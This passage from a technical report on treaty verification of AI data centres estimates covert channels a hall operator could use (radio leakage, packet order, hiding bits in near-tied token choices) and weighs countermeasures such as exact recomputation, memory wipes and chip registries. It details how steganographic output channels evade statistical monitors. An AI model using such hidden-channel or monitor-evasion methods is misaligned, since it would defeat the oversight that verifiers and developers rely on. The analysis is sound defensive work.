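| Choice of words in model outputs | 40 Mb/s | 19 hours | 1 hour | Exact recomputation |
| Order of packets, at one bit each | 375 Mb/s | 2 hours | 7 minutes | Fixed packet order |

### Radio waves, vibrations and power lines

Running computers give off radio waves, and software can vary them to send a message. In his research note on taps, Cankaya puts the fastest demonstrated leakage from memory chips at about 1,000 bits per second at 3 meters, falling to 100 at 7 meters. Sound and heat can also carry data, but much more slowly.

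MIRI's study of side channels, published in May 2026, cites a faster experiment in which researchers used ordinary memory chips to send 300,000 bits per second right beside the machine and 100,000 through 15 centimeters of concrete. One machine is still too slow to link two sites, but the reference hall has 25,000 servers. If 100 of them could transmit through the wall at once without interfering with each other, they would reach 10 Mb/s and could send a 4-bit update in three days. The receivers would have to be just outside the wall, where guards could find them.

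Purpose-built hardware is faster still. Laboratory devices have sent data through 6 centimeters of steel at 17 Mb/s, and household adapters send several Mb/s over power lines. Such devices have no legitimate use in an AI server, so finding one is strong evidence of cheating.

The MIRI author does not try to stop all leakage. The target is a few kilobits per second, which makes the defenses much cheaper. They rest on a formula for the most data a noisy channel can carry:

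C = B × log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B the width of the frequency band in hertz, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. The verifier can weaken the signal with metal and add noise with a jammer. To limit a one-gigahertz band to 1,000 bits per second, the verifier must make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some enclosures built for secret government work weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion. But AI racks need openings for air, water, power and fiber, so the example design combines a cheaper enclosure with other measures.

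The proposed design puts sheet metal around a unit of eight racks (576 chips), with a jammer inside. A sensor checks for forbidden signals, either by subtracting the jamming noise, which the verifier knows, or by listening during brief pauses in the jamming. Air gaps stop vibrations from passing between racks. Power cables are harder to secure because commercial filters let low frequencies through. At those frequencies, the unit's 64 cables could together carry between 0.6 and 4.3 Mb/s. The author expects that jamming and listening on each cable would cut this to tens of bits per second per cable. The parts for one unit would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks.

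The study is a survey of other people's experiments and products. It includes no original tests, and its example design has not been built.

The limit also applies to each unit separately. The reference hall would have about 350 units, and if each leaked 5 kb/s, the total would be 1.7 Mb/s, just enough for one highly compressed update a day. A verifier should therefore set the limit for the whole hall and treat its outer walls as a second barrier.

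### Timing, packet order and faked failures

The gateway's fixed release schedule removes most signals in the gaps between packets, but the operator can still signal by choosing how many packets to send in each release window. If a window lasts 10 milliseconds, a 100 Gb/s link can send up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in it, so the packet count carries at most 19 bits per window. That is 1.9 kb/s per link, or about 11 kb/s for the six links that 600 Gb/s of customer traffic would fill.

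The order of the packets could carry far more hidden data. The operator controls all the streams leaving the hall and can decide which customer's packet follows which. Cankaya and colleagues give no figure for this channel, but at only one bit per packet, it would carry 375 Mb/s over six full links. In the compact text format, the hall would send about 3 million packets of this size per second, so the channel would carry about 3 Mb/s. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the gateway send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window and put the connections in a set order. The operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections. A verifier has to get this part of the gateway right, because a joint run could use the channel if it stayed open.

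Faked failures are a much smaller problem. Meta's Llama 3 training had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, a rate that would mean 96 a day in the reference hall. If the operator chose the exact token at which each answer broke off, and answers could be up to 8,000 tokens long, each failure would carry at most 13 bits, for a total of a little over 1,000 bits a day.

That estimate counts only hardware failures, but connections also break for other reasons. With an average answer of 600 tokens, a full hall would send about 670,000 answers per second. If 1% of them stopped early and each stopping point carried nine bits, the channel would reach 60 kb/s, and sending a 4-bit update would still take well over a year. The verifier can search the hashed records for unusual failure rates. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest that the gateway could cause random failures, which would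 garble any message sent this way.

Telemetry needs stricter rules because the verifier cannot recompute a chip's temperature. A hall of 200,000 chips might produce 128 Mb/s of telemetry, and an operator that invented every reading could use it to send a 4-bit update in about six hours. Cankaya therefore proposes that the agreement fix the format, order and frequency of these reports. For example, 100 one-byte readings a minute for the whole hall come to 13 bits per second. He thinks such rules could limit the total hidden capacity of a 100,000-chip hall's outgoing traffic to around 100 bits per second, assuming the verifier has dealt with the largest channel, the model's own answers. He calls his figures informed guesses at best.

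### Small differences in model outputs

A language model scores every possible next token. The server adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A starting value called a seed determines all the random numbers, so a verifier who has the seed can repeat the choice. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found that over 98% of tokens matched on recomputation. Mismatches typically involved only two or three plausible tokens, whose totals were so close that a rounding difference could change which one was picked.

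A verifier who tolerates these honest mismatches lets the operator deliberately choose between two nearly tied tokens, and the pattern of choices can carry a message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much such a message could hold. The paper considers a hacked server that leaks model weights, but the same limit applies to training updates. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the tokens that the paper's check accepts could carry less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked tokens could.

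Cankaya and colleagues use this to calculate a rate for a whole hall. The model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so an unchecked token can carry up to 17 bits.

17 bits × 0.5% ≈ 0.1 bits per token

200,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 Mb/s

At this rate, 1 TB takes 2.3 days and a 4-bit update of the reference model takes 19 hours. An update at 0.22 bits per parameter takes about an hour, fast enough to synchronize every 500 ten-second steps. Once the gateway has dealt with signals hidden in timing and order, this is the only remaining channel through it that could link two sites.

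The estimate assumes that every chip serves customers at full speed and that the operator hides data in every answer. Chips that are secretly training cannot serve customers, so if half the hall trained, the channel would shrink to 20 Mb/s. The 0.1 bits is also rounded up from 0.085. Using 0.085 and the serving speeds behind the 600 Gb/s traffic estimate, the channel would carry about 26 Mb/s even at full load. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to stay well below their limit, because an operator who always picked unlikely tokens would stand out.

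Rinberg and colleagues measured the limit on ordinary chat prompts. An operator can instead invent customers and write prompts that produce many near-ties, and the researchers leave open how much this would help. They also prove tighter limits for a receiver who does not know the seed, but an operator who runs both sites can share the seed between them.

A later method, described in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), adds up weak evidence over many answers instead of judging one token at a time. It raises an alarm when the total becomes too unlikely for honest traffic. On four models, honest mismatches affected 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens. When the attacker did not know the seed and sent 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, the alarm came after a median of 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms.

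An attacker who knew the seed was harder to detect. On one model, the method detected a stream of 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers, but on another it had still not detected a stream of 0.030 bits per token after all 250 answers tested. Across the reference hall, the second stream would carry 12 Mb/s, enough to send a 4-bit update in two and a half days. A treaty verifier could calibrate the alarm on many more answers and check many more, so the test does not show that such a stream would stay hidden for a whole training run.

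Statistical checks also depend on knowing accurately what honest behavior looks like. Karvonen and colleagues found small deviations harder to detect when honest traffic came from two types of chip. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports that their method wrongly flagged honest models stored in 4-bit format when it compared them with full-precision versions. The operator would have to declare the exact format, and the verifier would have to rerun the model in that format.

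### Making inference exactly reproducible

If honest reruns always gave identical results, the verifier could treat every mismatch as a violation or a fault, and no one could use near-ties to hide data. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this is possible. Answers differ on the same equipment mainly because the number of requests a chip processes together varies. The company rewrote the programs that do the arithmetic so that this number no longer affects the output. A 235-billion-parameter model that had given 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs then gave the same output every time.

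The first version reduced throughput by about 61.5% according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), or about 20% according to Cankaya. The slowdown has since shrunk, and according to *Vosti* (2026), related methods are now in production in the inference programs vLLM and SGLang and at the company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reports little slowdown for its large V4 model.

Other researchers avoid rewriting the arithmetic:

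- *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates tokens quickly, repeats the calculation in a fixed arrangement, and releases the tokens only after this check.
- Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that the size of the batch changed only 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. They recheck only near-ties, which were 15% to 19% of steps on two models, and still get identical answers every time.
- Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, keep the shape of each batch fixed. In tests published in November 2026, this added 0.5% to 0.8% to response times and was more than twice as fast as vLLM's reproducible mode. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on one or two chips.
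- *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces rounded numbers with whole numbers, so that ordinary processors and AI chips give identical results. Its speed tests compare the method only with a slow version of itself.

Cankaya's method in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) does not change the operator's software. He found that standard inference programs already give identical results if the operator keeps the records he proposes, including the batch size at each step. The exceptions were some programs for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. An agreement could ban those programs. His software for imitating Nvidia chips does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, the type used in the reference hall, but several such models gave identical results when he reran them on real chips.

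Exact reruns also let the verifier catch hidden data by checking a random sample of answers. Suppose the operator filled 0.1% of its answers with hidden data at the full 17 bits per token. It could send 6.8 Mb/s and would need four and a half days to send a 4-bit update. If the verifier reran 3,200 random answers a day, it would have a 96% chance of picking at least one altered answer each day, and the operator's chance of finishing undetected would be below one in a million. Cankaya's estimates suggest that a few dozen server processors could do this many reruns without AI chips.

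The seeds need protection as well, because an operator who chose them freely could try many seeds and send whichever honest-looking answer fit its hidden message. The two parties could instead generate the seeds through coin flips, as the gateway does for packet headers.

Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where services use varied chips and software. Exact reruns are more realistic under a treaty than in an open market, because a treaty can require the operator to record its setup. These results all concern text, though. A hall that generates images sends far more data per chip, and the lowest bits of each pixel are a well-known place to hide data, so the verifier would need exact reruns for image models too.

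Where exact reruns fail, Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the gateway could add just enough noise to the scores to cover rounding differences, then choose the token itself. The extra trip would take microseconds per token, but the operator would have to let a shared device take part in writing every answer.

### Hidden data entering the hall

None of these measures limits what comes in, because the verifier cannot recompute customers' prompts and files. Cankaya and colleagues assume that these inputs can hide an unlimited amount of data.

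At full load, the reference hall reads about 345 million prompt tokens per second, or 11 Gb/s of text. With one hidden bit per token, a hidden site posing as customers could send in 345 Mb/s of hidden data, almost nine times the outbound estimate. Uploaded files could hold much more. If 5% of the incoming traffic were updates disguised as files, the hall could receive a 4-bit update every 83 minutes. A lower inbound cap would not help much, since ordinary prompts already need 11 Gb/s. Cankaya and colleagues mention that a device could reword prompts and re-encode images while keeping their meaning, but this might make the answers worse, and they leave it to future work.

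A joint run needs updates in both directions, so the outbound rate limits its speed. If the verifier tolerates outbound leaks of 0.1 bits per token, the two sites could complete a highly compressed exchange about once an hour. If exact reruns and the other measures hold outbound leaks to a few kilobits per second, the hall can receive updates but cannot return the merged model in time, and the joint run fails. The verifier can therefore stop a joint run without controlling hidden inbound data, but it then has no backup if the outbound checks fail.

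The open inbound side is more useful for work with large inputs and small results. At 345 Mb/s, a hidden site could send the hall an undeclared model the size of the reference model in under nine hours. The hall could then run that model in secret and send out only its text. Cankaya calculates that smuggling out 0.1% of the text a 100,000-chip hall can generate takes 1.6 to 3.2 Mb/s, and smaller amounts take proportionally less. To catch this, the verifier needs evidence of what the hall's chips are computing.

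## Reinforcement learning across the boundary and the checks a cap needs beside it

Reinforcement learning is the hardest training method to stop with a bandwidth cap, because most of its computation is inference, used to generate and score attempts. The attempts don't depend on one another, so a declared hall could generate them without exchanging gradients, while a trainer at a smaller site updates the model.

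New weights then go into the hall, while only text and scores come out. A tight outbound limit would spoil a DiLoCo run but does much less here, because the outgoing data looks like ordinary customer traffic and uses about as little bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that interconnect limits may not be effective in this case, and list as an open question whether an operator could make large capability gains this way.

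### The bandwidth of published runs

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which volunteers' computers around the world generated the attempts and a central cluster did the training. The model had 32 billion parameters, and each new version was 62 GB. Sending it to all volunteers took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mb/s. A full training step took about 22 minutes. The volunteers' computers kept working during the transfers, using weights up to two steps old, so the transfers added almost no time.

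Each step used 4,096 attempts. If all of them had reached 10,000 tokens, the run's longest target length, they would have totaled 82 MB at two bytes per token. Averaged over a step, the text would take 0.5 Mb/s in one direction and the weights 376 Mb/s in the other.

The run is better evidence about logistics than about capability. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and its score on a mathematics test rose only from 76.6 to 78.8, and its instruction-following score fell slightly.

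Generating attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them. If chips are equally efficient at both jobs, a hidden site of 10,500 chips could therefore train on the attempts generated by about 47,000 chips in the reference hall. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the ratio to rise because fewer attempts are useful on harder tasks.

The amount of data needed to send the weights has since fallen sharply. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights do not change in a typical step. This is because the 16-bit format rounds away any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004, while a typical step in reinforcement learning moves the weight by 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise copy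 in which small changes add up, and it sends a new value only when the rounded weight changes.

The receiver ends up with exactly the same 16-bit weights as it would from the whole file. In live runs over the internet with 7-billion-parameter models, updates averaged 108 MB instead of 14 GB. With 50 seconds of computing between updates, a 0.2 Gb/s link would keep the chips busy 90% of the time, while full copies would need 20 Gb/s to do the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports a reduction of about 100 times without any loss.

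The table applies a hundredfold reduction to the reference model.

| Cap | Full weights | Sparse update |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Gb/s for the whole hall | 36 minutes | 21 seconds |
| 300 Mb/s for the whole hall | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| 8 Mb/s per server | 16 days | 3.7 hours |
| 3.2 Mb/s per pod | 39 days | 9 hours |
| 1 Mb/s per pod | 124 days | 30 hours |

A hall-level cap barely hinders this kind of run. Pod caps still hinder it because they stretch the interval between updates from minutes to many hours, and the current model learns less from attempts written by an outdated one, though how much less is uncertain. INTELLECT-2 worked with a delay of two steps, and its developers suggest that four or five would be useful but call for more research.

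The figures are also extrapolated from 7 billion parameters to 671 billion. A receiver can use a sparse update only if it has the previous version, and the update grows somewhat if several steps pass between updates.

Splitting the training itself between sites is harder. Miahi and Belilovsky combined DiLoCo with reinforcement learning on four trainers, and cut each exchange for a 7-billion-parameter model from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. But training became unstable if they left more than four to eight steps between exchanges, compared with up to 500 in the original DiLoCo work. An operator avoids this problem if the hidden site can do all the model updates.

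### Three additions to a cap

A rough analysis from 2026, based on about a week of work, concludes that limits on communication would probably not slow training much by themselves. With current algorithms, it expects that any one of three additions probably would:

- The verifier accounts for more than 95% of the hall's computation or memory.
- The operator wipes the hall's memory every few minutes, and the verifier checks that nothing survived.
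- Recomputation leaves less than 0.01% of the hall's output unexplained.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds and was unsure whether anyone could install such measures quickly. After more discussion with others, the author became more optimistic, and judged in a later note that developing the measures at short notice is feasible, that proof of memory and recomputation will probably work, and that some prototypes are likely within months.

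### Accounting for computation and memory

To account for computation, the verifier reruns a random sample of the declared requests and records how much chip time and memory each one takes. It scales these figures up to all declared requests and compares the total with the hall's capacity. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of the capacity, 40,000 of the reference hall's chips could have been doing undeclared work.

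The 95% threshold comes from the assumption that an operator can hide about 5% of its chips. An unexplained 5% of the reference hall is 10,000 chips, which could at most roughly double the hidden site's computing power. If intelligence agencies were confident that fewer than 2,000 chips were hidden, the same 10,000 unexplained chips would multiply the operator's secret computing power by six, and the verifier would want a stricter threshold.

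Measuring to within 5% is difficult because software differs in efficiency. If the operator declares a program that writes 2,000 tokens per second per chip but secretly has one that writes 2,200, the declared work leaves 18,000 chips free. Cankaya suggests that exact reruns could narrow this gap, because the pattern of rounding errors depends on the batch size, the software and how the work is spread over the chips.

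An honest operator also has idle chips. If customers use 60% of the hall at night, the operator has to prove that the rest is idle. It could switch those chips off, which inspectors can check from power draw and heat, but it would then need time to restart them when demand rises.

Another check is proof of memory, in which the verifier has the operator fill spare memory with incompressible data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces under a tight deadline. A chip that has stored a secret model in that space cannot answer. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, an exploratory research note, describes a version for idle chips that needs little communication. The verifier sends a short random seed, from which the chip slowly computes enough data to fill 99% of its memory. The verifier then keeps sending new seeds. Each answer depends on all the stored data, and recomputing missing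 data would take too long.

The note does not establish whether this would work on an H100, because the server's CPU might be able to do part of the calculation and free the H100 for other work. Its scheme for chips busy with arbitrary work relies on cryptography that is far too slow to use. According to the note, the problem may not be worth solving with software at all, and American and Chinese technicians could instead set up inference servers together in a data center in Greenland.

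A memory check also has to show which machine holds the data. Cankaya estimates that a server needs about 100 nanoseconds to read its own memory and one to two microseconds to fetch data from another server. A probe could in principle detect the difference, but he knows of no one who has demonstrated this over a network. In June 2026 he said that other researchers' work on accounting for a hall's resources was still unpublished. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines the related question of whether an outsider can infer how heavily a chip is used from its computational effort and memory behavior, without trusting the chip's own reports.

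### Wiping the hall's memory

A memory wipe uses the same kind of challenge to erase everything, including any secret model. Amodo has begun to test it, and samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes the procedure:

1. The operator stops the service and starts each machine with a minimal operating system.

2. The verifier sends a seed. The machine fills its memory with values calculated from the seed, each of which depends on earlier ones.

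3. The verifier asks for values at random locations and allows about one millisecond for each answer. It asks only for values that would take longer than that to recalculate.

4. If the answers are correct, the operator reloads its normal software and the declared model.

In the test, the server's main processor could calculate 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, so the verifier would choose values that need at least 65,536 hashes. All the memory has to be full at the same time, or the operator could move secret data between devices during the wipe.

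Amodo first ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 MB of working memory as well as an attached disk. It then measured the speed of the calculations on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Scaling up these results gives an estimate of about 43 minutes to wipe a tray of the newer GB200 chips without disks. With 15 terabytes of disk storage, a wipe could take more than 24 hours, because the test disk slowed from an advertised 4,000 MB/s to an average of about 160 MB/s. samdorey expects that less than 1 GiB per system would escape the wipe, but Amodo has not yet worked out how to erase the memory in network switches.

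A 43-minute wipe cannot run every few minutes. A daily wipe would take up 3% of the operator's serving time, plus the time to reload the model. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. If lost serving time counted toward that budget, the operator could wipe every seven hours under the 10% limit, or every three days under the 1% limit.

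Less frequent wipes might be enough if each pod has a cap. After a wipe, the operator would have to send in the whole difference between the declared model and the secret one. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed 5% to 30% of a model's parameters in total. For the reference model, the changed values alone would take up 67 to 403 GB. Sending them in would take two to eleven minutes under a 5 Gb/s hall cap. Under a pod cap of 3.2 Mb/s, it would take two to twelve days, so a daily wipe would stop the run.

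It would not stop an operator who trained only 1% of the parameters, because those would arrive in about nine hours. The stricter threshold of a few minutes also guards against models made of many small, separate parts. Under the proposed limit of 100 KB/s per rack, only 6 MB could enter in a minute, and nobody is known to have divided a near-frontier model into useful parts that small.

Wipes and pod caps conflict because a tight pod cap forces the operator to keep storage inside each pod, while a fast wipe requires removing it. Wiping also deletes the stored intermediate results of long conversations, so the chips have to read the earlier text again. In an inference hall that serves AI agents, this rereading would add to the computing time lost during the wipe itself.

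### Leaving almost no output unexplained

Recomputation works against split reinforcement learning because the secret model changes with every update, so a verifier who reruns a sample with the declared weights will not get the same text. The operator can therefore send out attempts only within the part of the output that the check tolerates.

A loose tolerance for unexplained output would not hinder training much, because a trainer can discard most attempts and keep the most informative ones. In one published experiment, performance began to suffer when the trainer kept only one attempt in sixteen. If 1% of the output could pass unexplained, the trainer would receive one attempt in a hundred, which might still be enough. At 0.01%, it would receive one in ten thousand, which is far more selective than any published method.

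Checking the stricter threshold with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 random reruns without a mismatch. At the earlier example's rate of 3,200 reruns a day, this takes about nine days. Exact reruns now slow the operator down only a little, so this addition is closer to practical use than the other two, although the checks for a model like the reference model are incomplete.

The percentage limit is still too high for a very large hall. At full load, the reference hall sends 4.8 Gb/s of compact text, and 0.01% of that is 0.48 Mb/s, about the combined data rate of all the attempts in INTELLECT-2. A frontier-scale run would probably need many more attempts per update, but a verifier should still set both an absolute limit and a percentage limit on unexplained output.

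### Reducing the hidden compute

The operator also needs a site where it can update the model. Rahman assesses several ways to make such sites harder to assemble and rates how well each would work against private developers and against states.

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low |
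| Memory threshold for registration | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |

The registry would record each chip's owner and every transfer. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometers from the server. If a large number of chips stopped answering, that would alert the authorities. Many chips already in use lack the firmware for this, and an operator could build a hidden site with them.

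Whistleblower rewards need no new hardware. Rahman suggests copying a US financial regulator's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill to apply the same model to illegal chip exports. Rewards work best against evaders who scatter their chips, because more sites mean more staff who could report them. They are less effective inside a rival state, where employees may have no safe way to contact a foreign authority.

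The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires registration of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Fifty older A100 chips fall just below that limit but have 4,000 GB of fast memory, three times as much as 16 H100s, so they can hold a much larger model. Rahman's proposed memory threshold would close this gap by also requiring registration above 1,280 GB. This would cut the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader spreading training over such sites would need roughly five times as many for a model of the same quality, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more.

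One sentence in the paper puts the threshold at 4,000 GB, usually 17 or more chips. This appears to be a mistake, because it conflicts with the proposal's threshold of 1,280 GB, which nine of the 144 GB chips in the paper's tables would exceed.

The reference model's training state takes at least 5.4 terabytes, so no site below the threshold could update it alone. At least five such sites would have to share it over slow links. The threshold would not expose a hidden, unregistered site of 10,500 chips, which inspectors and intelligence agencies would still have to find.

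Rahman also rejects "bandwidth caps", but he means limits on ordinary internet connections, which would burden the whole population. His objections do not apply to a cap on a declared hall.

Even a successful search would not prevent every violation. The draft treaty bans fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training from scratch. At the speeds assumed for the reference hall, 10,500 hidden chips would pass the fine-tuning limit in seven hours, and 2,000 would pass it in a day and a half. An unregistered site with 16 H100s would take six months.

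### How long the limits would hold

According to a guess in the 2026 analysis, developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work around one of the three additions if verifiers implemented it early enough. The analysis also estimates that the measures would take about a year to install. Together, these periods would give governments around two years to develop security features inside the chips, which might remain effective for longer.

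The estimate assumes that AI systems are not yet speeding up the research. If an agreement began when AI systems could already invent new training methods quickly, then according to the analysis there is no fundamental reason why limits on communication would have to slow progress. A training update contains far more data than is needed to convey what the model learns from it, so it may be possible to compress updates much further. Models might also consist of many small, specialized components that rarely need to exchange data. Developers could also put off large runs for a while and test new ideas by training thousands of small models, each inside one pod, so that only the results would have to pass through the capped links.

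Sarbakysh and Moskvin put more weight on the remaining gap between training and inference. They think reasonable limits would slow forbidden training prohibitively, for example by a factor of 100, but they warn that further advances could bring training under the limits.

Rates of software progress suggest how long a margin of that size might last. Rahman uses a threefold annual gain in training efficiency without regulation, and 50% a year under a strict treaty that also restricts research. If the bandwidth needed fell at the same rates, a hundredfold margin would last about four years in the first case and eleven in the second. Progress in communication has been less steady. The discovery that most rounded weights stay the same cut the traffic for new weights about a hundredfold in one step, without new hardware.

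Who is right depends partly on how much one part of a model's training relies on what the other parts have just learned, which nobody has established. If it relies on them heavily, sites that rarely communicate will keep falling behind, whatever algorithm they use. If the reliance is weak, a cap mainly delays an operator until someone finds the right method, and AI researchers could make that delay short.
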